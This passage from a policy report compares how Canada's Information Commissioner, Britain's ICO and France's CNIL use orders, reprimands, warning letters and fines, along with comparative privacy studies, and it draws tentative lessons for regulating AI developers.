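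Orders increased partly because the power to issue them covered only newer complaints. Complaints made before 21 June 2019 could still lead only to recommendations, as the office's *2022-23 Departmental Results Report* notes, and the office was working through hundreds of them as late as 2022. Hardly any were left by 2024–25, so they cannot explain why orders were still increasing that year.

If the threat of an order works, more departments should give way before the commissioner has to issue one. This happened in an early case described in the office's *Annual report 2019–20*. The federal police were long overdue in answering a request, and they answered once they learned that Maynard intended to order them to.

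Immigration cases distort the totals, which makes them a poor guide to whether this happened generally. In July 2019 a few people began filing complaints in bulk about late immigration files. The immigration department accounted for 3,479 of the 5,528 investigations that the office closed that year, and in many of those the department had already answered the request. Complaints about the department later fell sharply, while complaints about the border agency, which holds much of the same data, rose, so a comparison that leaves out both bodies is fairer.

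| Share of investigations, without the two immigration bodies | 2018–19 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Settled, or dropped (usually because the department had answered) | 25% | 43% |
| Well founded | 34% | 24% |
| Both together | 59% | 67% |

At most, the figures suggest a modest gain in early settlement. The first row shows a large improvement, but the 2019 law also let the commissioner stop investigating a complaint, so the office may now drop some cases that it would once have recorded as well founded. Adding the two categories together largely avoids that problem and reduces the improvement to eight percentage points. The mix of complaints also shifted towards delays, which are easier to fix than refusals.

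Along with the power to give orders, the commissioner's office received C$1.7 million a year for its new duties and further money to reduce its backlog, so it could hire more investigators. The 2019 law also allowed the commissioner to publish her final reports, which confidentiality rules had mostly prevented. A department that gives way today may be worried about the order, the publicity or both, and the annual figures don't show which.

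### Evidence from particular departments

Library and Archives Canada, the national archive, provides stronger evidence that orders speed up answers to requests. In 2025–26 it went to court over 13 orders that had rejected its extensions as too long. In 69 per cent of these cases, it answered the request between two months and two years before the extended deadline it had set, then dropped the case. Those deadlines show roughly when the archive had planned to answer without an order. It may have set generous deadlines to protect itself, so the time saved could be smaller. Still, it is hard to believe that it would have answered all these requests so early by chance.

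The archive's general performance also improved. It received 109 orders in 2023–24 and 16 two years later, and the number of open complaints against it fell from 266 in 2021–22 to 101 in March 2026. Orders were probably not the only reason. In 2022 Maynard published an investigation into the archive's wider failings, and the archive responded with an action plan, new training and a simpler approval process. The office also credits leadership and funding. Advice thus contributed to the improvement even after the commissioner could give orders.

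Maynard issued no orders against the Privy Council Office in 2021–22, 12 the next year and 63 in 2025–26. In ten investigations in 2025–26, the office did not tell her whether it intended to comply, although the law required it to. Its approach to individual disputes had barely changed since the years when the commissioner could only make recommendations. In 2019 it rejected her recommendations on travel expenses but released some information after the people concerned had consented. In 2025 it rejected her view that officials' signatures were not private, and after she ordered their release, it again disclosed them only with the officials' consent.

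In 2025–26, 85 per cent of the orders required an institution to answer a request by a certain date, which the law already obliged it to do. Only 52 concerned refusals and similar disputes, where an institution might have to reveal something it wanted to keep secret. The record therefore contains more evidence about whether orders speed up slow organisations than about whether they make resistant ones give something up.

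Orders in harder cases are not always final either. Maynard ordered Export Development Canada, a government-owned lender and insurer, to release details of insurance policies in Honduras. The Federal Court upheld the order, but the Federal Court of Appeal found that the law protected the information. The case was long even though Maynard could issue orders, because the law was unclear.

Stoddart and other critics were right to expect more litigation. *A Skewed "Modernization"* (2026), a policy paper on reform of Canada's access and privacy laws, counted no new Federal Court cases involving the Information Commissioner in 2021 and 29 in 2025. The Privacy Commissioner, who still cannot issue orders, was involved in four in 2025.

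Institutions nevertheless challenged few of the orders. By February 2026 Maynard had issued 1,143, and 12 institutions had asked the court to review 69 of them, about 6 per cent, according to the Office of the Information Commissioner of Canada (2026). Many of these cases ended without a ruling. Of 16 challenges over delays still open in April 2025, institutions dropped 15 after answering the request, so for them going to court was mostly a way to get more time.

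### When a department ignores an order

By law, an institution that receives an order must either comply or ask the Federal Court to review it. When an institution does neither, as some have, Maynard has to ask the court for a writ of mandamus, which commands a public body to perform a legal duty. Until she gets one, the institution is breaking the law but faces no fine or other automatic consequence.

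In 2017 a speaker in Parliament had already cited a warning from Maynard's predecessor that an application for mandamus usually took about 18 months (openparliament.ca). When Maynard asked for stronger enforcement, she was told it was unnecessary because her orders would be binding. She later testified that it was "wishful thinking" to expect every institution to obey or go to court (openparliament.ca).

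Maynard's first application, in July 2023, concerned Trans Mountain Corporation, a government-owned pipeline company. The company admitted breaking the law, and the court issued the writ by consent that September. The person who had requested the records got an answer in January 2024. National Defence promised to release records on its COVID-19 policies by the end of November 2023 but missed the deadline, so she applied for a writ against its minister in December. Her office's *2023-2024 Annual Report* describes both cases.

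By March 2025 she had made eight applications, six of them against the Minister of National Defence, according to her *Letter to the President of the Treasury Board (March 2025)* (2025). A later one, against the Minister of Health, ended after about four months when the department carried out the order. These cases took less time than the 18 months critics had feared, but each cost public money to obtain what the institution was already obliged to provide.

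The compliance rate is unknown because the office "generally does not track" whether institutions carry out its orders, according to its *Questions and Answers* page. The low number of applications, nine for more than a thousand orders, therefore doesn't show that nearly all institutions comply. Maynard may never hear about a missed deadline unless the person who requested the records complains again.

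The power to issue orders still improved the commissioner's position. Under the advisory system, she had to persuade a judge that a department should release its records. Now, if a department ignores an order without challenging it, she only has to show that the order exists and that the department has not obeyed it. But the department can wait for her to act, and it loses little by waiting. A penalty that grew with each day of delay would remove the advantage of waiting, as would an order that the court could enforce immediately.

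These results do not apply directly to companies. A government department has no profits to protect, cannot move abroad, and has a minister who answers to Parliament, so one might expect it to obey more readily than a business would. Some departments ignored lawful orders anyway, which is a bad sign for unenforced orders in general. But penalties could make more difference in business than in government, because a fine against a company takes money from its owners, while a fine against a department only moves public money around.

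Speed would also matter more for AI. Old records are usually still useful after a six-month delay, but in six months an AI developer that ignored an order to hold back a model could sell it to millions of people and release its successor.

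## Britain's Information Commissioner: reprimands, warning letters and fines

Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) can fine companies and public bodies and order them to change how they use personal information, but it often does neither. Since 2022 it has replaced most fines for public bodies with published reprimands. In a campaign that began in 2023, it got hundreds of websites to change their cookie banners, mostly by writing to them. In both cases, the organisations knew that the ICO could take stronger measures.

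A new Information Commission took over the ICO's work on 30 September 2026, with the same powers but a board instead of a single commissioner, according to the culture department (DCMS) announcement *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). It still publishes its decisions under the initials ICO.

### From guidance to fines

| Tool, from mildest to most severe | What the ICO does | Binding? |
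|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Explains what it thinks the law requires | No |
| Agreed audit | Inspects an organisation's practices with its consent and recommends improvements | No |
| Reprimand | Formally finds that an organisation broke the law, and usually publishes the finding | No |
| Enforcement notice | Orders an organisation to do something or stop doing it | Yes |
| Fine | Imposes a financial penalty | Yes |

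The ICO can issue a warning as an intermediate step. Before it makes an order, it also sends a preliminary enforcement notice, which sets out the proposed order and gives the organisation another chance to change.

Like a report by Canada's federal Privacy Commissioner, a reprimand can recommend changes but cannot require them. An organisation can comment on a draft but cannot appeal to a tribunal afterwards. To challenge the reprimand, it would have to ask a court for judicial review. Some lawyers consider the lack of a tribunal appeal unfair, because a published reprimand can damage an organisation's reputation and encourage people to sue it.

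### The public-sector trial

In June 2022, the ICO (2022) told public bodies in an open letter that, for a two-year trial, it would issue more public reprimands and enforcement notices and would fine public bodies only in the most "egregious" cases. It promised to investigate breaches as before and to check that organisations made the improvements it asked for.

As part of the trial, John Edwards, then the commissioner, also met regularly with the chief operating officers of 11 large government departments and agencies, and his staff surveyed them about what they had learned from reprimands of other bodies. The reduction in fines also applied to councils, hospitals and police forces, but they received little of this extra attention.

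The results come mainly from the ICO's *Post-implementation review* (2024), which its own economists wrote. The ICO issued 60 reprimands to public bodies during the trial, up from 39 in the previous two years and 15 in the two years before that. It used enforcement notices and warnings less than it had intended.

According to the review, the ICO fined public bodies £1.2 million when it might otherwise have fined them £23.2 million. Both totals include cases it decided after the trial ended, among them its largest fine, £750,000 for Northern Ireland's police. Without those cases, it fined three bodies a total of £478,400, and the fines it might otherwise have imposed total about £15.3 million. Nearly two thirds of that £15.3 million comes from one case, in which an outside company used the Department for Education's database of learners for commercial purposes. The ICO reprimanded the department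 instead of imposing a proposed fine of about £10 million.

### What the reprimanded bodies changed

In *Statement on the public sector approach*, Edwards (2024) listed several changes that followed reprimands. A council revised its procedures to avoid wrongly disclosing children's information, a health trust stopped sending sensitive information in bulk emails, and a hospital wrote a policy to keep records from going missing when it retired old filing systems.

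Reprimands also affected organisations that had not received them, an influence that a simple compliance rate would not capture. After reprimanding the Department for Work and Pensions for failing to black out key information, the ICO asked the network of chief operating officers what they had done in response. Seven of the ten departments that answered had changed their internal procedures, and four had updated staff training or run awareness campaigns.

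It is harder to tell how much of this the ICO caused. Several organisations told its reviewers that they had made changes because they discovered a breach, and one said it had already dealt with nearly everything in its reprimand by the time the reprimand arrived. The Ministry of Defence gave the ICO more credit, saying that a reprimand over its backlog of people's requests for their own data had helped it find the resources to clear the backlog. The ministry also said the ICO was one of several reasons for its reforms after a separate email breach, and had made them happen faster.

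The ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026) describes a more recent case with the same difficulty. In October 2024 the Home Office introduced a border watchlist system without a proper way for staff to correct mistakes, so officers could wrongly detain travellers. It set up a temporary reporting system a year later, and by March 2026 it had removed about 5,000 incorrect records. The reprimand came in November 2026, so it cannot have caused those corrections, although the investigation may have.

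### A regulator reviewing itself

The ICO deserves credit for publishing a review that includes plenty of criticism. The economists who wrote it had not designed or run the trial, but they worked for the organisation whose policy they were judging. They asked people who deal with the ICO professionally what they thought of it, and some may have been reluctant to criticise their regulator.

The samples were also small. The main survey covered 22 data protection officers, the staff responsible for compliance inside central and devolved government. Nearly half said their organisation had introduced or improved procedures because of the trial. Eight thought more contact with the ICO had improved compliance, and another eight saw no change.

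The review does not directly measure how well public bodies looked after personal data. Complaints about these bodies were 17 per cent higher in the trial's second year than in the year before it began, and their reports of data breaches rose in both years. The ICO had said from the start that it did not expect these figures to reflect the trial's effects, which is reasonable because an organisation that takes the law more seriously may report more breaches. The case for the trial therefore depends largely on what officials said about it.

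There was no control group either, since the ICO reduced fines for the whole public sector at once. However, it gave some bodies more attention than others, which allows a rough comparison. Central departments got fewer fines and more contact with the ICO. Their officers were fairly positive, though four of the 22 said they had lost influence and only three said they had gained any. The rest of the public sector mostly just got fewer fines. Officers there, especially in health and policing, often complained that senior managers no longer feared the ICO and so had stopped taking them seriously.

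In individual comments, one officer said they had avoided publicising the new policy at work because staff who still feared a fine were more likely to comply. Another, in a central department, said its lawyers were describing the risk of enforcement as low. A third was glad that the ICO had fined some bodies, since this kept the risk real. These are anecdotes, but they come from people whose daily work is trying to get organisations to obey the law, and they suggest that reprimands had more effect when a fine still seemed possible.

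### Do reprimands deter?

Critics of the policy think that a reprimand is too mild to make a public body spend money on security or change a convenient practice. The Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, objected to the trial in an analysis that Computer Weekly covered. The usual example is the Electoral Commission, which oversees elections. Hackers got into its systems in 2021 and gained access to copies of the electoral registers, which held about 40 million people's details. The commission had not taken basic security precautions, but the ICO only reprimanded it, as Local Government Lawyer's *The public sector and compliance with GDPR* recounts. The ICO estimated that it would otherwise have fined the commission about £1 million.

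The ICO argues that fining a public body takes money from public services, so the people harmed by a breach "get punished twice". Eighteen of the 22 officers in its survey agreed. Governments have no profits for a fine to reduce, and their managers may care more about public embarrassment. Most of the officers considered published reprimands an effective deterrent for this reason. Edwards also argued, in an interview about private companies, that large fines tend to lead to long legal battles, and his office's fine against Clearview AI led to one.

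The argument that fines harm public services is stronger for some bodies than others. One organisation told the reviewers a fine could force it to stop funding a victim support group. But the Department for Work and Pensions said a fine would not directly affect its services, because the law obliges it to serve everyone who qualifies. When a Whitehall department pays a fine, the money goes back to the Treasury that funds it. A fine on a Scottish or Welsh body also goes to the Treasury in London, so the devolved budget loses that money.

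The ICO's argument also applies only to fines. An enforcement notice costs a hospital only what it must spend to obey the law, yet the ICO issued few of them during the trial. It could have reduced fines while issuing more enforcement notices. It took this approach in October 2026, when it gave the Metropolitan Police both a reprimand and an enforcement notice over failings linked to an outside data platform (Muncaster, 2026, *ICO Reprimands Met Over Third-Party Data Leak*).

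In December 2024 Edwards decided to keep the policy. The ICO's *Public sector approach* (2025) now explains what could make a breach serious enough for a fine, such as a threat to someone's life, a high degree of negligence or a similar past breach. In the ICO's *Regulating for impact with our public sector approach* (2025), Edwards said he could also take concerns to senior officials, parliamentary committees or Parliament itself. These steps could plausibly replace a fine for a government body, but a private company has much less to fear from them.

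He also cited progress in Scotland, where almost half of local authorities were meeting at least 90 per cent of their obligations on requests for personal data, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Information watchdog to continue with its public sector approach*. That figure is weak evidence of what the ICO achieved without an earlier figure, or one for authorities the ICO had not worked with, for comparison.

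The trial is decent evidence that publicity can prompt well-connected departments to review their procedures. It is much weaker evidence that reprimands deter breaches, and the comments from hospitals and police forces suggest that they do not.

### Letters about cookies

Cookies are small files that websites store on visitors' devices. Advertisers use some of them to track people, and British law requires websites to get consent first. The ICO had already told websites in guidance to make it as easy to "Reject All" advertising cookies as to "Accept All", but many of the country's most popular sites ignored it.

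In November 2023 the ICO wrote to the companies behind 53 of the top 100 sites, giving them 30 days to comply or face enforcement action, according to its *Commissioner warns UK's top websites to make cookie changes* (2023). ITPro's *ICO threatens to name and shame cookie consent rogues* reported that the ICO also threatened to name those that did not comply.

| Date | Sites | Result |
|---|---|---|
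| November 2023 | Top 100 | 53 received warning letters |
| January 2024 | The same 53 | 38 had changed their banners and 4 had promised to |
| September 2024 | The same 53 | 1 had neither complied nor found an alternative |
| January 2025 | Top 200 | The ICO had raised concerns with 134 |
| December 2025 | Top 1,000 | 979 passed their most recent test and 21 failed |

The first response was quick. Ten weeks after the letters, the ICO (2024) said it was preparing to write to the next 100 sites and then the 100 after that. But in reply to a freedom of information request, the ICO (2024) admitted that it had sent no more letters by September. The ICO (2025) resumed the campaign in January 2025 and extended it to the top 1,000 sites.

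The ICO needed little formal action, according to the latest figures, which it published in December 2025 (ICO, 2025). Of the 979 sites that passed, 415 did so without intervention, and the other 564 failed at first but changed after the ICO contacted them. It began with letters, opened investigations where those did not work, and issued preliminary enforcement notices in only 17 cases. About 96 per cent of the sites that initially failed had changed, nearly all of them before the ICO drafted an order.

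Nobody outside the ICO can easily check these figures. The ICO (2024) declined to name the original 53 sites, telling another requester that doing so might discourage them and others from cooperating. In March 2026 it withheld the list of 1,000, according to *IC-479478-B9S0* (2026), an entry in its log of information requests. A site also needed to pass only on the day of its most recent test, and the ICO worried that some would go back to their old practices.

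The split between 415 and 564 doesn't measure the campaign's effect exactly either. Some of the 415 may have changed because they expected a letter. The ICO also persuaded the companies that provide many sites' cookie banners to make them compliant by default, which may be why some of the 564 changed. Even so, it is hard to believe that hundreds of sites would have made the same change in the same two years if the ICO had done nothing.

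### Why advice alone does not explain it

The top 100 sites had already received the advice as guidance, but 53 of them had not followed it. After the letters, 38 of those 53 changed within ten weeks. The rule and the sites were the same, so something about the letters must have made the difference.

The letters combined two new elements, a notice to each company that its own site was breaking the law and a threat of enforcement. An advisory body could have given the notice, but it could not have threatened enforcement by itself. The results do not show how much each contributed, though the ICO credits the "threat of enforcement action", at least for the sites that held out longest. Many of these companies also operated in Europe, where the French authority had already fined Google and Facebook heavily for making cookies harder to refuse than to accept.

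The campaign is therefore better evidence for Ayres and Braithwaite's theory that a regulator with severe sanctions can do most of its work by persuasion. It does not prove that polite letters work on their own. Measuring how much the sanctions mattered would require an advisory body to send the same letters to similar companies, which no one has done.

Besides the threat, three conditions helped the ICO, and they can be compared across the cases. Adding a "Reject All" button takes little technical work, though it can cost a site advertising income. The rule was simple enough for a company to know whether it was breaking it. Anyone could see a violation by visiting the site, so the ICO could find violations and check that they were gone without the company's help.

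| Case | Cheap to change? | Clear rule? | Visible from outside? | Credible next step? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookie banners | Usually | Yes | Yes | Order or fine | Nearly all changed |
| Reprimanded public bodies | Varied | Usually | Often not | Fine unlikely | Some changes, doubtful deterrence |
| Bell's targeted advertising | No | Fairly | Partly | Court, or an order from the telecoms regulator | Gave way within a week of publicity |
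| Facebook and Cambridge Analytica | No | Disputed | No | Years in court | Refused |

Four cases are too few to show which condition matters most, particularly as all four conditions were favourable in the easiest case. Bell suggests that a company may accept an expensive change if it faces enough pressure from elsewhere. The cookie campaign is a better test of cost, because the rule, the regulator and the threat were the same for every site. Most of the first 53 changed their banners. Of the 11 that had neither done so nor promised to by January 2024, all but one had complied by September or adopted "consent or pay", which makes visitors choose between accepting tracking and paying for access. The companies that chose this model probably depended more on advertising, and they found a way to protect that income instead of just adding a button. They got a compromise, as the ICO later published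 guidance on how to use the model lawfully.

The threat was also more credible for cookies than it might be elsewhere, because the ICO could test a site from its own office and needed little evidence beyond what appeared on the screen. Even so, its investigation of cookies at the gambling company Sky Betting and Gaming took nearly two years, according to Slaughter and May's *The ICO's cookie focus is extending to ad tech*. If many of the 53 sites had refused at once, the ICO might have struggled to pursue them all. A dangerous capability in an AI model is much harder to see than a missing button, and a tester may need the developer's cooperation to find it and to confirm that a fix has worked.

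## France's privacy authority and the comparative studies of Europe

France's privacy authority, the Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL), began ordering websites to fix their cookie banners in May 2021, two and a half years before Britain's ICO sent its first warning letters. The CNIL routinely issues orders and fines, so its record gives a good idea of what formal powers add to advice. The best-known comparisons of several countries are less favourable to such powers, because some of the strongest results were in places where an authority could only advise or where the rules were vague.

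### From notice to fine

A CNIL case begins with a complaint or an inspection. In 2025 the authority received 20,150 complaints and carried out 323 inspections, according to its *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026). Inspectors visited premises in about half of the inspections and worked online in most of the others, where they may use an assumed identity. The CNIL can punish an organisation just for ignoring its questions, as it did 14 times that year.

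The CNIL's *Les procédures de sanction* lists four options for the authority's president when an organisation has broken the law. She can close the case, remind the organisation of its duties, issue a formal notice or start sanction proceedings. A formal notice carries no fine. It orders the organisation to comply by a set date, and the president closes the case if it does. The electricity company EDF, for example, received a notice in February 2020 and answered it that October and November. The president's letter, *Clôture de la décision n°2019-035* (2021), records that she closed the case a year after the notice because of the steps EDF had taken.

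If the organisation does not comply, or if the president skips the notice, the case can go to a separate committee. The president does not sit on it, so the person who brings a case does not judge it. The committee can impose a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover. It can also order changes and add a penalty of up to €100,000 for each day of delay. Since 2022 a single member has been able to decide simple cases and impose fines of up to €20,000.

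The president can also warn an organisation before it breaks the law. In 2025, after complaints about a university's plan to film and record students during remote exams, she told the university to rethink the project before starting it. Her warning resembles what an AI institute does before a model's release, except that she could have followed it with an order.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
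| Formal notices | 168 | 180 | 143 |
| Sanctions | 42 | 87 | 83 |
| Sanctions that included a fine | 36 | 75 | 78 |
| Total fines | €89.2 million | €55.2 million | €486.8 million |

These figures come from the CNIL's annual report for 2023 and its summaries *Sanctions and corrective measures* for 2024 and 2025. Most of the fines are small. In 2025, 67 of the 83 sanctions went through the simplified procedure, while two decisions accounted for 98 per cent of the total amount fined, as the law firm Hogan Lovells pointed out.

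The summary for 2025 does not give the share of notices that the CNIL closed without a sanction, but the totals allow a rough estimate. The CNIL issued 491 notices and 212 sanctions over the three years. Even if every sanction had followed an ignored notice, 279 notices, or 57 per cent, would have led to no sanction. The true share is probably higher because the CNIL can impose a sanction without first sending a notice, though some recent notices may still lead to sanctions.

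Victor Nicolle, the CNIL's director of inspections and sanctions, said that about 90 per cent of the websites that received notices over HTTPS, the standard way to encrypt web traffic, now comply. Some of those sites would have upgraded anyway, so this rate overstates the effect of the notices. Inspectors can check HTTPS remotely, as they can cookie banners.

The French system has a daily penalty, which Canada's Information Commissioner lacks. The committee attached such penalties to 41 orders in 2024 and 2025 and decided to collect the money in 11 cases. Some of the 11 may concern older orders, but most organisations seem to obey in time, though a sizeable minority do not. A daily penalty also works only on a company that expects to have to pay it, and Clearview AI apparently did not.

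French courts rarely overrule the CNIL. In 2025, the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, upheld the CNIL's position in 97.5 per cent of 80 rulings. That rate is less impressive than it sounds, because most challenges come from people who want the CNIL to reopen a complaint. Only 11 of the 89 new challenges that year concerned sanctions.

### Cookie banners in France

The CNIL published new cookie guidelines in October 2020 and gave websites six months to adapt before it enforced them. From April 2021 it checked 125 sites online and sent 94 notices in May, June and December, according to the CNIL's *Evolution of practices on the Web regarding cookies* (2023). It closed these cases once the sites had complied.

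The CNIL treated the largest companies differently because, in its view, they must have known about the new rules and could follow them immediately. In February 2021 it told Google that refusing cookies should be as easy as accepting them, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, but Google had not complied by the end of the year. In decisions dated 31 December 2021 and published the following week, the CNIL fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million. DLA Piper (2022) reported that the companies had three months to make refusal as simple as acceptance, after which each would owe €100,000 a day.

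Google promised to change its practices, DW reported in *France fines Google, Facebook over cookies*. In April 2022 it began adding a "Reject all" button to its search engine and YouTube, first in France and then in the rest of Europe, including Britain. Facebook's owner, Meta, was more guarded at first, telling IT Pro that it was reviewing the decision and pointing to a new settings menu. The CNIL later wrote that the international companies it had fined often made the required changes throughout Europe.

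Google had known the CNIL's view for ten months and kept its old design, then announced a change within days of the decision. This is good evidence that the sanction changed its behaviour. The daily penalty may have mattered less than it appears to, because at €100,000 a day it would have taken about four years to equal the fine Google had just received. The prospect of another large fine was probably the greater threat, particularly as the CNIL had already fined Google €100 million over cookies in December 2020.

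The CNIL could move this quickly because the cookie rules let it act by itself against any site with visitors in France. Those rules come from a different law than the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country of a company's main European office usually leads on cross-border cases, and for many American technology companies that country is Ireland.

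The CNIL also tried to measure the effect on the web as a whole. Its researchers monitored France's 1,000 most popular websites from January 2021 to August 2022 and counted the third-party cookies, mostly from advertising companies, that each site placed before the visitor made any choice. The share of sites placing more than six fell from 24 to 12 per cent, and the share placing none rose from 20 to 29 per cent.

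That is a large change in 19 months, and it measures what sites did rather than how many promised to comply. But the CNIL was evaluating its own campaign and had no comparison group of sites outside its reach. Advertisers were also looking for alternatives to third-party cookies in those years, so some of the decline would probably have happened anyway. The CNIL warned that the counts do not show whether a site is legal, because some sites need third-party cookies to work.

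In a survey for the CNIL in June 2022, people refused cookies 39 per cent of the time. An easy way to refuse therefore deprives websites of a good deal of advertising data, which helps explain why so many waited for an order.

### What the 2025 fines add

In September 2025 the CNIL fined Google another €325 million and the online clothing retailer Shein €150 million. It presented both decisions as part of the cookie plan it began in 2019, according to its *Cookies and tracking devices*.

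Google had shown advertisements that looked like emails in Gmail without users' consent. It had also failed to tell people clearly, when they created an account, that using its services meant accepting advertising cookies. The CNIL took its two earlier sanctions into account. Those sanctions had led to the new button but had not made Google careful about consent elsewhere in its products. Canada's Privacy Commissioner had a similar experience with Facebook, which accepted recommendations in 2009, only for the same kind of problem to return later on a larger scale.

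An inspector who looked only at Shein's cookie banner could have missed that the site placed some cookies without asking and did not respect visitors' choices. A company can easily add a button and still ignore what people click. The CNIL found these problems in August 2023 but did not fine Shein for another two years, and the case against Google took three years from the original complaint.

Nicolle thinks enforcement has improved practice, because the breaches his inspectors find are now less often elementary ones, such as a missing banner. Hogan Lovells complained in 2025 that the CNIL punishes companies first and leaves others to infer the rules. That seems unfair about basic cookie rules, which the CNIL had published and explained years earlier, but it may be more accurate about less settled questions, such as advertisements in an inbox.

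### Notices and letters compared

The CNIL got the biggest companies to change first, while the ICO eventually reached more sites. In all, 564 sites changed after the ICO contacted them, six times the number that received notices from the CNIL in 2021. Most of the first 53 sites changed within ten weeks of receiving the ICO's letters, whereas the CNIL took from May to December just to send its three waves of notices.

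But the ICO benefited from starting after the CNIL. By the time it wrote its first letter, Google had been offering British users a "Reject all" button for over a year. Large publishers had read about the French fines, and the suppliers of cookie banners already had French customers to satisfy. French sanctions may therefore partly explain why the letters worked so quickly.

A French formal notice also makes the regulator's seriousness clear to a company that is unsure of it. The notice is milder than a fine, but it contains a decision and a deadline, so the company doesn't have to guess whether it is only advice. The closest British tool is the enforcement notice, which the ICO has used sparingly.

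### Flaherty's advisers and licensers

None of these cases shows how an authority with few powers would have fared in the same country. The Canadian historian David Flaherty approached that question in *Protecting Privacy in Surveillance Societies* (1989) by comparing West Germany, Sweden, France, Canada and the United States. He used government documents and interviews with the agencies' leaders and staff during the 1980s. For each country he examined how legislators had written the privacy law, how officials applied it, and how independent the agency was in practice.

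Under a 1973 law, organisations in Sweden generally needed a licence from the Data Inspection Board before they could set up a computerised register of personal data. West Germany's federal commissioner could only advise, yet Flaherty judged that the commissioner had influenced the federal government more widely and deeply than the Swedish board had influenced Sweden's public sector.

This may be partly because a board that must approve each register spends much of its time on applications, most of them for routine uses. An adviser can choose the few systems that worry it and study them closely. Sweden eventually dropped its licensing requirement, even though licensing forces organisations to tell the authority what they are doing, which can be valuable when a technology is new and nobody knows where the dangers are.

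Flaherty's finding is the best support in this literature for a purely advisory body, but it is limited. It concerns government departments, not companies, and the computers of the 1980s. It rests on one researcher's judgement of what he read and heard, often from the agencies themselves. German officials may also have been readier than others to follow expert advice about the law. A licence is permission to begin, so the comparison offers little evidence about an authority that mostly advises but can order an organisation to stop.

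Flaherty later held that kind of power as British Columbia's first information and privacy commissioner, from 1993 to 1999. The experience changed his mind about the powers Canada's federal Privacy Commissioner should have. He told a parliamentary committee in May 2008 that he had considered an advisory role satisfactory in the 1980s, but that officials were not listening to the commissioner, whom he called a "toothless watchdog" (House of Commons of Canada, *Evidence*, 2008).

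Flaherty based his argument on experience in the provinces. He said he could get the attention of British Columbia's government because he could order it to do something. He also described a heart patient at the Ottawa Hospital who had warned staff that her former husband and his new partner worked there. The partner looked at the patient's records anyway, and Ontario's commissioner ordered the hospital to make specific changes. Flaherty expected such orders to be rare and thought their main use was to bring officials "to the table".

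He was then an adviser to Stoddart, the federal commissioner, and her office had commissioned an essay from him on reforming the law, so he was not independent. His change of mind is still significant, because he had written the leading study in favour of advice and had since tried the alternative. The two positions can also be reconciled. In 1989 he preferred an active adviser to a board that approves applications, and in 2008 he still wanted an active adviser, but one with the power to issue orders held in reserve, which is close to what Ayres and Braithwaite recommend.

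### Inside the companies

*Privacy on the Ground* (2015), by Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan of the University of California, Berkeley, examined how companies handled privacy in the United States, Germany, France, Spain and Britain. Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed almost one hundred people, including leading corporate privacy officers, regulators and other specialists. They told the privacy scholar Daniel Solove in an interview that researchers knew a lot about privacy laws but little about what companies actually did and what prompted it.

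Mulligan and Bamberger found the strongest privacy management in Germany and the United States, where privacy officers had the most power and took the greatest part in company strategy. The two countries' privacy rules were very different, but both sets left a lot unspecified. In France and Spain, where the rules were more detailed, companies tended to concentrate on compliance processes and did less to build privacy into their business.

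Vague rules could plausibly have this effect. A company that can satisfy the law with a checklist will give the job to its legal department, which checks the forms when the product is nearly finished. If nobody can say in advance exactly what the regulator will accept, the company needs someone with good judgement and has to consult that person while it is still designing the product.

This works only if the company expects the regulator to act. The US Federal Trade Commission enforces a broad ban on unfair and deceptive practices, and American firms had to take its opinions seriously because they could not be sure what would provoke the next case. The American part of the study is therefore not evidence that advice works without enforcement powers behind it.

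The interviews also do not prove that vagueness was the cause. German law already required many companies to appoint an internal data protection officer, which would strengthen such officers regardless of how clear the other rules were. The interviewees were leaders in their field and had a professional interest in describing their work as important. With only five countries, almost any difference between them could explain the pattern.

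The study also measured how companies organised themselves, not how well they treated people's data. American firms did well in it, yet Facebook was under an American privacy order when it let an app collect the data behind the Cambridge Analytica scandal. A senior privacy officer can improve many small decisions and still be overruled when a lot of money is at stake.

A later European comparison, *EU Personal Data Protection in Policy and Practice*, confirmed the results for Britain, Germany and France, according to its foreword. The foreword's writers describe the book as a continuation of their own earlier work, so their judgement is not independent.

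The French results also predate the GDPR, which took effect in 2018. When Bamberger and Mulligan did their interviews, European authorities often could not impose serious fines. The interviews show that detailed procedures produced paperwork in France, but not what French companies do now that the CNIL can fine them up to 4 per cent of their turnover.

The GDPR has since spread the German idea of an internal officer across Europe. By 2025, 109,249 organisations in France had appointed one, but they shared only 39,174 people, so the average officer served nearly three organisations. A shared officer may be enough for a village council, but is unlikely to have much say in a large company's strategy.

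### Do fines change behaviour?

The GDPR is useful for comparison because every member state has the same law, but some authorities enforce it much more actively than others. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), an international study of online tracking, reports that by March 2026 European authorities had imposed 833 fines, totalling about €3 billion, just for processing data without a sufficient legal basis.

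Large totals can give a false impression of the risk to an ordinary company. If all of the CNIL's 78 fines in 2025 had gone to the 109,249 French organisations with a data protection officer, about seven in every 10,000 would have been fined. *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS* (2025) used a similar measure to compare the payment card industry's security standard with laws such as the GDPR, and associated the card standard's low compliance with weak enforcement. The comparison is suggestive, but the schemes cover different organisations and duties, so many things besides penalties could explain their different compliance rates.

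Comparing countries under the same law avoids some of these problems. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (2026) looked for banners that offered no way to reject cookies, and collected 287 enforcement cases about cookies from a public database. It then tested whether a country's compliance correlated with its number of cases and, separately, with whether its authority had published guidance. Separate tests are useful because the CNIL used both enforcement and guidance, and its own evaluation cannot distinguish their effects.

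A correlation between cases and compliance is hard to interpret. An authority may open more cases because the websites it oversees comply less, which would make enforcement look useless or even harmful. A single fine against Google can change more banners than a hundred small cases. A company that redesigns its banner for the whole of Europe after a French fine will also raise compliance in countries whose authorities did nothing.

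The legal analysis in *Adtech and Real-Time Bidding under European Data Protection Law* (2025) suggests that the chance of a fine matters more than its maximum size. In real-time bidding, advertisers compete in an automated auction to show an ad to a particular visitor, using data sent to many companies at once. The paper argues that the industry breaks the GDPR on a large scale, mainly because authorities have too few staff, expect long appeals and struggle to reach companies outside Europe. It also says that compliance improved dramatically in many other sectors once serious fines became possible, and that a few serious fines might be enough to get others to comply.

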